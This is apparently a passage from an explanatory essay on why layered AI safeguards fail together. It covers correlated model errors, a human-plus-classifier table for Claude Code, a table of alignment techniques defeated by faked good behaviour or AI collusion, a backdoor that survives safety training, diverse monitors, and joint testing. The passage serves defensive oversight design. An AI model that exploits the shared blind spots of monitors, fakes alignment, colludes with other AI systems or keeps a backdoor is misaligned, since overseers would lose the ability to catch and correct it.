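Raising an alarm whenever the programs disagreed would have worked better against shared mistakes than taking the majority answer. The majority was wrong at least once in 32% of the possible groups of three. All three programs could have been wrong together in at most 8%, because the rest each included a program that never failed. But a single poor program would set off an alarm every time it was wrong.

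This experiment measures mistakes in writing code, whereas an AI monitor has to judge someone else's actions. Two studies from 2025 looked at other kinds of answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when different companies had built them.

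*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A company that uses one strong model to check another may therefore get less protection than either model's accuracy suggests. Neither study measured harmful actions by agents, and both used models that newer ones have since replaced. Their results are a reason to test whether safeguards make the same mistakes, but they don't provide a value to use in the formula.

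### How much a person adds to an automatic check

The study of 1,053 testers lets us calculate directly whether two very different safeguards, people and Claude Code's automatic check, fail together. Anthropic published the counts but not the calculation that follows.

| | Person rejected the command | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
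| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People rejected six of the 116 commands that the machine missed. If their decisions had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have rejected about 16 (116 × 143 ÷ 1,053). A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100 if the 1,053 results were independent of each other.

Together, the two safeguards stopped 943 commands, so adding human review to the automatic check raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. At the made-up company, preventing that extra 0.6% of harm is worth less than a cent per action, while each human review costs $2.

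Overlap explains only part of this poor result. Even if the misses had been unrelated, people would have raised detection to only 90.5%, because they caught so little. A weak safeguard can add almost nothing, even if it differs greatly from the others.

Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it showed the same few commands to many testers, the 116 misses might come from only two or three commands, and the apparent overlap could be an accident of which ones it chose. Because people caught only six of those misses, the true share of the machine's misses that people would catch could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The people in the study were approving routine prompts during coding work, and a specialist who investigates a few suspicious cases might catch many more of them.

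### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about techniques for making AI systems safe in the first place. They compare seven:

- **Human feedback** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those people with a model that follows written principles.
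- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results.
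- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
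| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
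| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Adding human feedback, AI feedback or weak-to-strong generalisation to current training methods takes the fewest resources, but these three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They would often prioritise research on a technique with different weaknesses over research on a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They think combining debate with representation engineering is promising because each compensates for most of the other's weaknesses, but nobody yet knows whether the two would work together in practice.

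Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Two techniques that they list with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

One experiment gives firmer evidence that safeguards can fail together. Researchers planted a backdoor in a model, so that it behaved badly only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. Training on human feedback, examples of good behaviour, and deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

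### How a backup can make things less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that an extra layer of safeguards can reduce safety, a worse outcome than the wasted money considered so far. He was writing about nuclear sites, where the usual response to a threat is to add more guards.

Part of his argument is that a backup can itself introduce shared faults. Each new guard might be working for the thieves, and one traitor may be enough to defeat all the others. An added safeguard also caused the 1966 accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Metal plates that engineers had installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. An AI monitor with access to every agent's records likewise gives an attacker one more way to reach those records.

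Reviewers can also become less careful when they share responsibility. Suppose one reviewer at the made-up company catches 60% of the harmful actions they see, and the company adds a second reviewer. If each relies on the other and their catch rates fall to 35%, the two together miss 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of harmful actions. The first reviewer alone missed 40%, so paying for a second reviewer has made protection slightly worse.

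Sagan's remaining concern is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Each booster joint on the space shuttle had two rubber seals, and having a backup made managers more willing to keep flying after the first seal showed damage. Both seals in one joint failed when Challenger launched in 1986.

The made-up company could make the same mistake with its three layers. Its managers believe the layers let through 0.8% of harm, so they give the agents work with five times the expected loss. If 5.4% really gets through, the company loses $0.27 per action, more than the $0.20 it would have lost with one layer and the original work.

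Sagan showed how redundancy can backfire but did not measure how often it does. The engineers who maintain a software monitor might become less careful when another is added, though the software itself won't. His argument is most useful as a reason to check what people do after a new layer is added. If reviewers catch a smaller share of planted errors, or managers start approving riskier work, part of the new layer's benefit has been lost.

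### Making safeguards differ

A capable adversary, whether a person or an AI system, can search for the gap that all the layers have in common. Closing such gaps requires layers that find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by different methods. For two different safeguards, A and B, the formula becomes

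chance that both miss = miss rate of A × miss rate of B + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if both safeguards tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch the cases the other misses. Suppose half of all harmful actions are thefts of data and half are deletions. Safeguard A misses 10% of the thefts and 30% of the deletions, and B does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but only 3% of harmful actions get past both, less than the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

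Nuclear engineers have long used backups of different designs, because identical backups protect a plant if one of them breaks, but not if they all contain the same design fault. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes protection systems with several channels of different design. Each channel reads data from the plant separately and can shut the reactor down on its own.

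Giving safeguards different information is probably the best place to start. Even a very capable monitor cannot tell where an agent got a job number if it sees only the agent's actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's automatic check with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository was public or private. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

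An agent's actions, its written reasoning and its internal activations can each reveal something the others don't. In the Anthropic and Google DeepMind tests described earlier, a probe combined with a monitor that reads text did better than either alone, although Google DeepMind's gain was uncertain. But if developers train both monitors on examples generated from the same written rules, both may miss a danger that the rules don't cover.

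A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning may become less effective over time. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. A company that relies on such a monitor should therefore retest it whenever the agent's model changes. The company should also withhold the reasoning from at least one other monitor, so that a persuasive but false explanation cannot mislead them all.

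Claude Code now divides the information between two checks. A probe looks for hidden instructions in the web pages, files and other material the agent reads, while the classifier judges the agent's actions. In an outside test with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times, no attack succeeded against three Claude models with these protections. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without them, so the test could hardly show how much the protections added.

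**Different model families** should help if their training has left them with different blind spots, but the experiment by Ron and colleagues shows that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that they have. The made-up company could run the same planted cases through candidate monitors from three vendors and choose the one that catches the most cases its current monitor misses, which might not be the most accurate candidate. A second vendor also protects against an outage or a faulty update at the first, but adds a contract, a bill and another company with access to the data.

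**Different owners** can prevent failures that have nothing to do with models. If one engineer writes the rules for every layer, any danger that engineer overlooks will be missing from all of them. If one administrator can switch everything off, so can anyone who steals that administrator's password. The made-up company could have its security team write the permission rules and its software engineers tune the monitor, and each team could decide separately what counts as harmful. Making each team answer for its own layer's results would also make it harder to assume that someone else will catch a problem. The teams' lists of harmful actions will sometimes conflict, and someone will have to settle the differences.

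The layer that differs most from the others may be one that does not judge actions. A sandbox blocks access to the customer database whether or not a command looks innocent, so it is unaffected by the ambiguous requests that monitors misjudge. It fails for other reasons, such as a mistake in its settings.

### Testing the layers together

In a live system, a later layer never sees what an earlier one has already blocked, so ordinary records hide most of the overlap. A company has to test for it separately, without carrying out the harmful actions:

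1. Collect harmful cases from people who did not build the safeguards, and keep some of the cases secret from those who did.
2. Run every case through every layer, even if another layer has already caught it.
3. Multiply the layers' separate miss rates and compare the result with the share of cases that all of them missed.
4. Read the cases that all of them missed and look for a common reason.
5. Judge any proposed new layer by how many of those cases it catches.

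Checking whether safeguards fail together doesn't require a huge test. With 200 planted cases, the made-up company should expect one or two to get past all three layers if misses are unrelated, and about 11 if 5% of harmful actions pass every layer, which is a large enough difference to notice. But the planted cases need to be as varied as real harm, because a test that leaves out ambiguous requests will not reveal that every layer fails on them.

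The company should also test whether its safeguards depend on the same equipment. If three monitors read the same log, for example, all three will fail when the log does. To check for this, the company could pause the agents, switch off the logging system for a few minutes, and count how many monitors stop working.

The company can use these results to compare two possible fourth layers, each costing $0.01 per action. Its three existing layers let through 5.4% of harm. Another layer of the same kind would catch 80% of harmful actions when tested on its own, but adding it would save only $0.003 per action. A different kind of layer that catches just 40% of harmful actions, but does equally well on those the other layers miss, would save $0.021 per action, about seven times as much. Only this second option would save more than it costs.

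Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 gets past every layer, a company would need to test about 300,000 realistic harmful cases and have at least one layer catch every one. Few companies could collect that many, and the agents would probably change before the test was finished. If a single harmful action could ruin the company, removing the agent's ability to take it is safer than relying on such a test.
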